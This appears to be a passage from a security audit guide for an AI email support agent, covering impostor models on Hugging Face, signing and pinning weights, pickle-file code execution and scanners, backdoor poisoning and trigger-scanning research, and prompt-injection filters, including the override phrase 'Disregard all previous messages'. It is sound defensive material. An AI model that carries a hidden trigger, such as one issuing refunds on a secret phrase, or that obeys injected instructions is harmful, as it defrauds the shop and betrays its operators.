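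In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, under the publisher name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added malware for Windows. The repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

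HiddenLayer believes those numbers were almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor measure of how many people ran the malware. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. A model's popularity on a hub is therefore no evidence of who published it.

An impostor can also take over a genuine name. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's name followed by the model's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could re-register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that requested the model by name would then load the replacement.

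Users may get no warning. If the publisher moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so they kept working. Once somebody else registered the old account name, the redirect stopped and the same requests reached that person's model.

Unit 42 tested this with names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered in their catalogues. On both platforms, deploying the test model gave the researchers access to the environment that ran it. Unit 42 later removed the harmful part of its test models. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publisher no longer exists and blocking their deployment.

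Checking the signature against an expected identity would stop both kinds of impostor, provided the real publisher signs its models.

### Pinning, copying and verifying at load

Even without a signature, the shop can prevent a model from changing unnoticed after approval. It first pins the model to an exact revision. On Hugging Face, this means using a commit identifier, which refers to one saved state of the repository, instead of `main`, which refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a revision to protect against repository updates.

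The pin has to be a full commit identifier, because a publisher can move a branch or tag to a different commit. Git computes the identifier from the repository's contents and history, so an impostor who re-registers the name and uploads different files cannot reproduce it, and the pinned download should fail.

To find unpinned models, the auditor searches the shop's code for model names. The search should include default settings, comments and example notebooks, since Unit 42 found reusable names there.

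Unit 42 also advises organisations to scan and verify important models, then copy them to storage they control. The support agent's servers should load the model only from this internal registry, so that changes on the public hub can't affect them. The auditor then checks who can change the registry. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023) found that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could modify every model the organisation owned. In the shop's registry, only the approval process should have write access, and the servers should have read-only access.

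The shop has to verify the model again when a server loads it, because somebody may have changed the copy since the download. CoSAI recommends doing this immediately before loading. Companies often skip this step or do it by hand. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models but that enforcement on the serving side remains manual. The paper also describes an existing Kubernetes tool that adds a verification step to workloads with a particular label. A workload without the label would start without the check, and someone setting up a second server in a hurry could easily miss this.

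The auditor tests the check on a copy of the system:

- The approved model, unaltered, must load.
- After the auditor changes one character in the template, the server must refuse the model.
- After the auditor adds a file that the manifest doesn't list, the server must refuse it.
- If the auditor signs the unaltered model with a different identity, the server must refuse it.
- If the auditor removes the label that triggers verification, the server must refuse to start or verify the model anyway.

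For each check, the server should log the manifest's digest, the signer and the result. The model should also be kept in a read-only folder so that no other process can change it between the check and loading.

Verifying the weights at every start doesn't take very long. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB, so computing its digests takes 140 seconds at an assumed speed of 1 GB a second. The signed Llama 3.1 in NGC is 131.43 GB and would take 131 seconds at the same speed. Large models usually consist of many files, and OMS software can compute their digests in parallel. Processing four files at a time would cut the 140 seconds to 35, if the disk can deliver 4 GB a second.

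This delay occurs only when a server starts, not for each email. About 32 emails arrive in 140 seconds, and the old server can answer them if the shop keeps it running until the new one is ready. The delay is therefore a poor reason to skip the check.

### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

Many organisations change a model before running it, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or by compressing it to save memory. Either step produces new weights with new digests, which the publisher's original signature doesn't cover.

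The usual form of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Often someone other than the publisher quantizes a model and uploads the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two held no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, so nobody could repeat the quantization from the published record and expect an identical file.

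A signature from whoever quantized the model would show who made the file, but not that it came from the original weights. To verify that, somebody has to repeat the quantization on the original weights and get the same digest.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce model files from four repositories that had published most of their inputs. Using only the model descriptions, they reproduced none of the files in the widely used four-bit format. When they added the compiler setting and the exact precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, the weights of seven of the eight files they tested matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. For one model, they also tried to recompute the calibration data, which records the weights that matter most. The new version changed 141 of the model's 335 parts, so a verifier needs the original calibration file.

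The easiest solution is for the shop to quantize the model itself, starting from the signed original. It records the digests of the original and the calibration file, the version and build of the software, and the settings, then signs the result. The auditor can repeat the job with the same program on the same machine and compare digests. In Liu and Tsai's tests, repeating a job ten times under those conditions always gave an identical file.

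Fine-tuning is harder to check this way, because repeating it is expensive and may not give identical weights. The auditor has to rely on the shop's records of the original model, the training examples and the settings. If the fine-tuning produced an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server adds to the original, the manifest has to include the adapter.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some production models involve dozens of parties, and that verification becomes a bottleneck when each has to vouch for its own part.

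The shop also needs to know where every derived version is running. If the publisher withdraws the original model because of a backdoor, the shop has to withdraw its quantized copy too. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* warns that withdrawal is difficult once people have cached a model, built it into other systems or fine-tuned it. To test the records, the auditor names the original, asks for a list of every server running a version derived from it, and compares the list with the digests in the servers' logs.

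### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built and protecting the build against tampering. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA records identify who or what ran the build and list its instructions, parameters, environment variables and the digests of all inputs.

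In 2023, Google proposed treating training as a build and the training data as one of its ingredients. A record of how a model was made is valuable because inspecting the finished model cannot settle whether somebody inserted bad behaviour. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models well, but recommended existing SLSA build services for jobs that don't need graphics processors. The shop's quantization could be such a job, since the software Liu and Tsai studied runs on an ordinary processor.

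The shop is unlikely to get a comparable record for the training. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, only 14% of which had disclosed training datasets. A sentence in a model description is also much weaker evidence than a signed record with digests. For most downloaded models, the auditor will have to mark how the publisher made them as "not established".

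An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as the original model, datasets, template, software and licences. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, has a version for machine learning. The list is most useful after an incident, when an organisation needs to know quickly which of its systems contain a particular model or dataset. Anyone can write a list, so it proves nothing by itself. To check it, the auditor picks a few entries, computes the digests of the corresponding files on the server and compares them with the digests in the list. A list fails this check if it doesn't include digests.

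CoSAI groups these practices into three maturity levels, which are separate from the three levels of AISVS:

| CoSAI level | What the organisation can verify | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Who signed the model, and that its files are unchanged | A valid publisher's signature on the downloaded model |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | How the model connects to the models and other parts it came from | The shop's signed record links the quantized model to the original's digest |
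| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Signed details of how the model was made and how it performs, which software checks against policy | The server refuses any model without an approved build record and test result |

Level 2 seems a sensible target for the shop if it quantizes the model. At level 1, it could verify the download and then run a quantized file that nobody has traced back to that download.

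### When the publisher does not sign

In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). A commit signature covers one change to a repository and is different from an OMS signature, which did not exist then. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026), so the 2023 share is a weak guide to how many are signed today.

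The figure for ordinary software is higher, though still low. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion changes to software projects. This is a share of changes, while the Hugging Face figure is a share of repositories.

A few publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which measured signatures on Hugging Face and three other registries, found that making signatures mandatory increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality. OpenSSF and Google's model hub Kaggle have built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This would help with adoption, but a signature made at upload cannot show that the file is unchanged since training. CoSAI wants publishers to sign as early as possible because an insider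 could change the model between training and upload.

If the support agent's model has no signature, the shop can still collect weaker evidence:

- The publisher's official website links to the account that offers the model.
- The publisher lists the files' digests somewhere other than the download page, and they match.
- A second download of the same commit, from another computer and network, gives the same digests.

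The shop then writes its own manifest and signs it with its own key, so the servers can verify the model as they would one signed by its publisher. The shop's signature shows that the shop approved these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not where they came from. If the shop approved an impostor's model, that model will still pass the check. The audit report should therefore record the publisher's identity as supported by indirect evidence, and give the reasons.

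### Models behind a provider's interface

Suppose the shop stops running its own model and sends its requests to a provider instead. It has no weight files, so it cannot compute a digest or check a signature. The encrypted connection confirms that the requests reach the provider's servers, but not which weights the provider runs there.

The auditor can check that the shop requests a specific dated model version, because a general name such as "latest" lets the provider change the model at any time. The log should record the model name returned with each answer. The contract should require the provider to announce changes and explain how it protects its weights, preferably with a report from an outside auditor.

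If the provider hosts someone else's open-weight model, the shop should also ask exactly which repository and commit the weights came from, and whether the provider keeps its own copy. Unit 42's tests on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry show why the shop shouldn't rely on a well-known cloud company's name alone.

The shop can also send a fixed set of test emails every week and compare the results. If the model chose the right tool for 196 of 200 emails last week and for 171 this week, something has changed, and the shop should ask the provider what. Small differences mean little, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Steady results don't prove that the weights are the same, since a swapped model could behave normally on all 200 emails. An audit of a hosted model has to rely mostly on the provider's word for provenance, and the shop should set the agent's permissions accordingly.

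## Checking what a model file can do once it is loaded

A valid signature identifies a model's publisher, but a signed model can still be malicious. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which tampered software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Pearcy therefore recommends scanning models for malicious code as well as signing them. Signing a file after the scan lets an organization confirm that its servers run the file it scanned. Pearcy wrote this for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

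Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which can run as soon as a program loads the model, from poisoned weights, which contain harmful behaviour learned in training. Malware scanners can find the code, but poisoned weights need a different kind of test because they are ordinary numbers.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, group the risky instructions into imports, calls and alterations. A typical file of model weights uses all three:

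1. Python imports the function that creates an ordered dictionary, which is a table of names and values.
2. It calls this function and gets an empty table.
3. It alters the table by adding each layer's weights under the layer's name.

The same kinds of instruction can import and call a function that deletes files or opens a network connection. Pickle handles these functions the same way as the one that creates a table. If the shop's model server loads a malicious pickle file, the code in it runs with the server's permissions before the model reads any email.

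The safetensors format has no instructions for the loader to execute. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader only has to copy into memory. GGUF also restricts files to fixed kinds of data.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The 929 include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

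### Restricted loading

PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`. This mode stops with an error if a pickle file tries to import anything outside a list of permitted functions. Qin and colleagues know of no attack that does harm by combining functions on this list.

The code around the list can still have flaws. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Checking only that the shop's code used restricted mode would have missed this flaw, so the auditor should also read the PyTorch version from the running server.

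Restricted loading rejects some harmless models too. According to Qin and colleagues, the research loader PickleBall, which also uses a list of permitted functions, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 YOLO models, which detect objects in images. A developer who gets such an error may turn off the restriction or add a function to the list. The auditor searches the shop's code for `weights_only=False` and for added functions, and asks why each is there.

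To test the restriction, the auditor loads a harmless file that needs a function outside the list of allowed functions. That file must fail to load with an error, and an ordinary model file must still load.

### Code, templates and settings beside the weights

Using safetensors protects only the weights. A model's folder usually contains other files, and some of them can run code as well.

| File | What the loading software does | What the auditor checks |
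|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Copies the numbers into memory | The server loads its weights from this file |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Carries out pickle instructions | The shop's registry doesn't contain it |
| Python files | Runs them if the shop allows repository code | The option is off, or a person has reviewed this exact version |
| `config.json` | Builds the model from these settings, which can name Python files to run | It names no code that the shop hasn't approved |
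| `chat_template.jinja` | Runs it as a small program to arrange the text for each request | A person has read it, and the server restricts what it can do |

Some publishers supply Python code with their model because standard software doesn't support its design. Hugging Face's Transformers library can run this code if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the server's permissions, whatever format the weights are in. The settings file can also name code in a different repository, and the shop's pinned model revision doesn't cover that code. If the shop needs such code, it should review the code, keep its own copy and pin that version separately.

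Chat templates use Jinja, a small programming language. The Transformers library runs them in a restricted environment, but a different model server may not, and a hostile template could then run commands on that server. Even a restricted template can add an instruction to the model's input whenever an email includes a certain phrase. This would look like a backdoor in the weights, although nobody had changed them. Templates are usually short enough for the auditor to read in full.

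A folder may also contain the same weights in both pickle and safetensors format. The shop should delete the pickle copy from its registry so that a server can't load it by mistake.

### How scanners decide

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It then checks those functions against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both.

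A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Using a list of permitted functions instead raises many false alarms, because the scanner flags everything else. Both methods rely mainly on a function's name, which isn't always enough to tell whether its use is harmful. For example, many YOLO models use Python's `getattr` function to retrieve parts of the model, but an attacker could use the same function for harm.

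Scanners can also give different results for the same file. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes tests on a demonstration model that calls a dangerous function when a program loads it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, reported the function, but ModelScan found nothing suspicious when run over the local folder of downloaded models.

In 2025, the security companies Sonatype and JFrog each disclosed vulnerabilities in PickleScan that let malicious files pass. Some came from gaps in its list of forbidden functions. In other cases, PickleScan skipped or couldn't read a file that PyTorch would still load. The maintainers fixed these flaws in later versions, so the auditor should record which version the organization runs.

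Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns count only the files each scanner managed to scan.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a forbidden list | 833 of 1,051 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
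| Fickling | A permitted list | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | A language model judges how the file uses unlisted functions | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The test set is harder than a normal selection of downloads. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the harmless files and had marked another 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. An alert therefore needs investigation and doesn't prove that a publisher is dishonest.

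DITTO follows PyTorch's own steps to find the pickle data, simulates the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and gives the relevant part of the simulation record to a language model to judge. This design keeps false alarms low but makes the verdict probabilistic. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The missed files only demonstrated an attack, for instance by printing a message, but they still ran commands that a model file doesn't need.

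A malicious file could also contain text meant to influence the judge. DITTO resisted such text in a preliminary test, but that is thin evidence. Because its creators also assembled the test set, DITTO seems best used for now to help a person investigate another scanner's alerts.

### Why a failed scan must count as a rejection

ModelScan scanned 83 of the 92 malicious files and missed seven of those 83, a miss rate of 8.4%. If the shop accepted every file that produced no alert, it would let in those seven and the nine that ModelScan couldn't scan, or 17.4% of the malicious files.

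PickleScan has a similar problem despite its 0% miss rate. Seven of the malicious files had pickle data hidden where PyTorch would find it but the three older scanners would not. None of the three could scan them, so the miss rates exclude these files.

The shop should therefore reject a file if the scan crashes, times out, skips part of it or returns no result. Cloudsmith, which sells a software registry, gives an example policy that blocks any Hugging Face model whose scan is incomplete or has a result other than "safe".

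The rule is a heavy burden for organisations that rely on pickle. With ModelScan, it would reject roughly a quarter of the harmless files in the test: 209 that the scanner couldn't process and about 37 that it flagged. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face's own scans returned a "safe" result for 5,840 of 9,544 pickle files, so a policy like Cloudsmith's, applied to each file, would block the other 39%.

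The shop can avoid most of this work because the support agent's approved model uses safetensors. Its registry can accept only safetensors weights and the few text files the model needs. The registry should confirm the format from each file's contents, since anyone can rename a pickle file. Cloudsmith's second example policy blocks files by extension, including GGUF, so a shop that runs a GGUF model would need an exception.

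The auditor tests the registry on a copy of the system:

- The approved model must pass.
- The registry must refuse a harmless pickle file renamed to `model.safetensors`.
- It must refuse a damaged file that the scanner can't read.
- With the scanner switched off, it must refuse even the approved model.

Many intake systems could fail the last test because a developer may have let files through during a scanner outage to avoid delaying other work.

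### Converting a pickle file in a sandbox

If a model exists only as a pickle file, the shop can convert it to safetensors. Conversion requires loading the file, so it should take place in a new microVM with no network access, credentials or customer data.

1. The shop records the original file's digest, scans the file and copies it into the sandbox.
2. A short script loads it in restricted mode and saves the weights as safetensors.
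3. The shop copies out only the new file and deletes the sandbox.
4. Software outside the sandbox checks that the file is valid safetensors and that the names and shapes of its weights fit the model's design.
5. The shop repeats the conversion in a second sandbox and checks that both results contain the same numbers.
6. It records the digests of the original and the converted file and signs the converted model.

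For a simple file of weights, the script can be this short:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("/in/model.bin", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
copies = {name: w.clone().contiguous() for name, w in weights.items()}
save_file(copies, "/out/model.safetensors")
```

The sandbox needs enough memory for two copies of the weights, which is 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

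If restricted loading fails, the shop should choose another model or have a specialist examine the file. Loading it without restrictions would run any malicious code inside the sandbox, and that code could change the weights before the script saves them. The converted file couldn't run code, but its weights might contain a backdoor. Conversion also can't remove a backdoor that was already in the original weights.

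### Backdoors in the weights

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor. Researchers trained models to continue English text in English unless it contained a fixed trigger sequence, in which case the models switched to French or German. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see an ordinary English-language model.

In the support agent, a backdoor could make the model request the largest permitted refund whenever an email contains a particular phrase. The phrase could be something that doesn't look like an instruction, such as an unusual description of a broken glass.

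An attacker can plant a backdoor in someone else's model by getting poisoned documents into its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents this takes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

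At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

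The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. A shop that fine-tunes its model on old support conversations therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few hundred poisoned ones. Customers write only one side of each conversation, which limits what an outsider can teach the model. But if the shop also trains on replies from a hijacked agent, an attacker may have influenced both sides.

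Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching languages, so their study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a support agent issue refunds. More complex behaviour may take more examples to teach. The team also didn't measure whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had added those backdoors by fine-tuning.

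### Searching for a backdoor

Microsoft developed a scanner that searches a model for triggers without any information about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted this way.
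2. It finds pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten strongest candidates and measures how much each changes the model's answers. A large enough change marks the model as backdoored.

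The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5% of the time. The researchers also created 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, with only two kinds of behaviour. The final step requires scoring the behaviour, and the published version scores only fixed answers and insecure code. For the support agent, the shop would have to add a score for unusual tool calls, such as refund requests in reply to questions about opening hours.

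Microsoft's scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples, which not every model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by text expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from this model was related to the backdoor. The samples were short and all used the same settings, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning or tone is harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

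In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor knows which harmful behaviour to look for. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments in turn and ranked them by how often they caused that behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the candidates, which a real auditor couldn't do.

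Longer triggers make this kind of search impractical. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and testing every pair of candidates would take more than 86 billion. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* makes the model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, without needing any special word.

Many ordinary words can also make a poorly protected model misbehave. In one model, 97% of random candidates changed the answer to a safety check, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself. The shop has good reason to reject it even if nobody finds a trigger.

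Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. It failed on models trained specifically to evade it, and Khilar offers no fix for this.

Recovering backdoor triggers that are based on meaning is still largely an open problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this for models whose harmful behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

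### What a clean result means

The risk that remains after a clean scan depends on how common backdoors are and how many of them the scanner can find. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. If these all resemble the fixed-sentence backdoors in Microsoft's test, the scanner finds 88 and misses 12. With no false alarms, 9,912 models get a clean result, and about 1 in 830 of them has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan.

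If only half the backdoors are of this kind and the scanner finds none of the others, it misses 56 of the 100, and about 1 in 180 models with a clean result has a backdoor. An attacker who has read about the scanner could choose a trigger that it misses. The scanner also often relies on a backdoor responding to approximate versions of its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could stop this.

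A scan is still worth running on an open-weight model from a little-known publisher, since it may expose a careless attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner as a useful layer of assurance that cannot certify a large model. The scanner also doesn't examine the agent's saved notes or harness, and the shop can't run it on a hosted model.

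The audit report should name the scanner and its version, the digest of the model, the behaviours the scanner scored and the result. The auditor can defend the conclusion that the scan found no trigger for fixed answers or unusual refund requests, but not the conclusion that the model has no backdoor. Whatever the result, the auditor should assume that a backdoor may remain and check that the payment service would still reject a refund above €50.

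## Checking where input filters sit and how they decide

A model with clean weights can still follow instructions in a hostile email, so the input filter should catch those instructions. The auditor needs to know which texts the filter examines, how it classifies them and what the harness does if the filter returns no result.

Checking a form field is much easier. If every order number at the shop has two letters and six digits, a one-line rule can reject everything else. Parameterised queries give databases similarly firm protection. The program sends its command and the customer's text separately, and the database never runs the text as a command.

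Language models have no equivalent, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Because a model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the filter has to judge what a text means. It can mistake a harmless email for an injection or miss a hostile one that contains no suspicious phrases.

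### Four kinds of filter

A pattern rule searches for specific wording, such as "ignore" followed shortly by "instructions". Anyone can read the rule and see why it flagged a text, but attackers can evade it by rewording. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test in which 75 patterns raised almost no false alarms but found only 14% of the malicious texts. David C advises being wary of any list of forbidden phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. Patterns work better on text with a fixed form, such as imitations of the markers a harness puts between messages.

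A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of harmless and malicious text and gives each new text a score. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, it labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's "injection" label because it was too broad to be useful. An email that poses as a note from the shop's accounts team may therefore get a low score if it doesn't try to override earlier instructions.

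Classifiers also do badly on text that looks unlike their training examples. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 classifiers on tool output from simulated agents. One of them, PIGuard, gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00. The output's structured format was part of the problem, since removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. The shop's order records also have field names, which could cause false positives there too.

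A judge is a language model that gets the text along with a question about it. Liu's judges received the user's request and one tool result, and had to say whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The wording of the question affects which attacks a judge catches. Liu's question was about actions, and one judge missed nearly all the attacks that only changed how the assistant answered. The same question would not work for the support agent, because a hostile customer is the user and did ask for the action. The shop should instead ask its judge whether the email tries to change the refund procedure.

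A separate judge may be useful even if the agent's own model can recognise an injection, because recognising an attack when asked is evidently a different ability from resisting it in the middle of a task. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models both as judges and as agents on web pages that contained injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the separate detection test.

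As the agent's model processes an email, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation detector uses a small classifier, usually called a probe, to check them for signs of an injection. The shop can only do this with a model whose internals it can access, and it would probably have to retrain the probe after replacing or compressing the model. Fomin, whose work Liu cites, trained probes on 18 datasets and found that they did worse on a dataset left out of their training.

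Input filters differ widely in delay and cost. The model-hosting company Groq lists its price for the larger Prompt Guard in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. *MINE* (2026) and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) give timings for language models used as detectors.

| Filter | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | *The Mirror Design Pattern*: under 1 ms | Almost nothing to run, but somebody has to maintain the list |
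| Trained classifier | Meta: 19.3 ms (22M) or 92.4 ms (86M) for 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor | Groq: $0.04 per million tokens. Chen and colleagues: about $0.18 per 1,000 web pages for their own detector |
| Language model as judge | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*: 14.3 ms for a compact model trained for this job. *MINE*: responses two to three times slower when a detector model read a long, attack-inflated input | Chen and colleagues: $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 web pages for the largest general models |
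| Activation detector | Little beyond the agent's own reading of the text | Little computation, but training and access to the model's internals |

A guard model's size is a poor guide to its speed, because the serving set-up also affects the result. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison, a model with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 ms and one with 0.6 billion took 37.2 ms. The shop therefore has to time the filter on its own servers.

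Groq would charge about $0.41 a day to filter the support agent's 20,000 daily texts if each filled one 512-token window, so cost is no reason to leave a channel unfiltered. Running a judge on every text is harder to justify, but the shop could use one for texts with middling scores.

### One email through the filter

Suppose the customer with the broken glasses attaches her correspondence with the courier, which is 6,000 tokens long.

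1. The harness extracts plain text from the attachment.
2. It normalises the characters, removing invisible ones and replacing unusual variants of a letter with the standard one.
3. It splits the text into 14 overlapping windows of up to 512 tokens.
4. The classifier scores each window. Thirteen score 0.05 and the ninth scores 0.93.
5. The harness compares the highest score with the shop's threshold of 0.9.
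6. Since 0.93 exceeds the threshold, the harness blocks the text, flags it or removes part of it.

The ninth window contains an automatic reply from the courier: "Disregard all previous messages about this parcel." Flagging this reply is a false alarm, and the harm this does depends on step 6.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange guide to AI threats and controls, recommends normalising input with a standard Unicode conversion, removal of invisible characters, and case-folding, which makes capital and small letters equivalent. Ordinary lower-casing can fail because, on a server with Turkish language settings, it turns "IGNORE" into "ıgnore", with a dotless "ı", and a rule that looks for "ignore" no longer matches. The Unicode conversion does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so OWASP also recommends mapping look-alikes to a single form before matching.

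Some of these changes belong only in the filter's copy. For example, mapping look-alike characters would damage a Bulgarian customer's name in the model's copy. Deletions should apply to both copies. If the harness deletes hidden comments only from the filter's copy, the model reads text that the filter never checked. The auditor should compare the two copies for one test email.

A page's format can also change the verdict. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format) and as an outline of the page's elements. Of the attacks that one model detected, it caught 18% in only one of the three versions. The filter should at least get the version that the agent's model will read.

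### Windows and thresholds

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the parts in parallel. It does not prescribe an overlap, but without one, neither part would contain all of an instruction that crosses a boundary.

With an overlap of 64 tokens, each new window starts 448 tokens after the previous one. The first window covers 512 tokens of the courier correspondence and leaves 5,488. Dividing 5,488 by 448 gives 12.25, so the harness needs 13 more windows, or 14 in total. Any passage of up to 64 tokens fits inside at least one window.

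At the speed Meta reports for the larger model, scanning 14 windows one after another takes about 1.3 seconds. With enough capacity to scan them in parallel, it takes little longer than scanning a single window.

Each window is also another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless 14-window document is:

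```
1 - 0.999^14 = 0.0139, or about 1.4%
```

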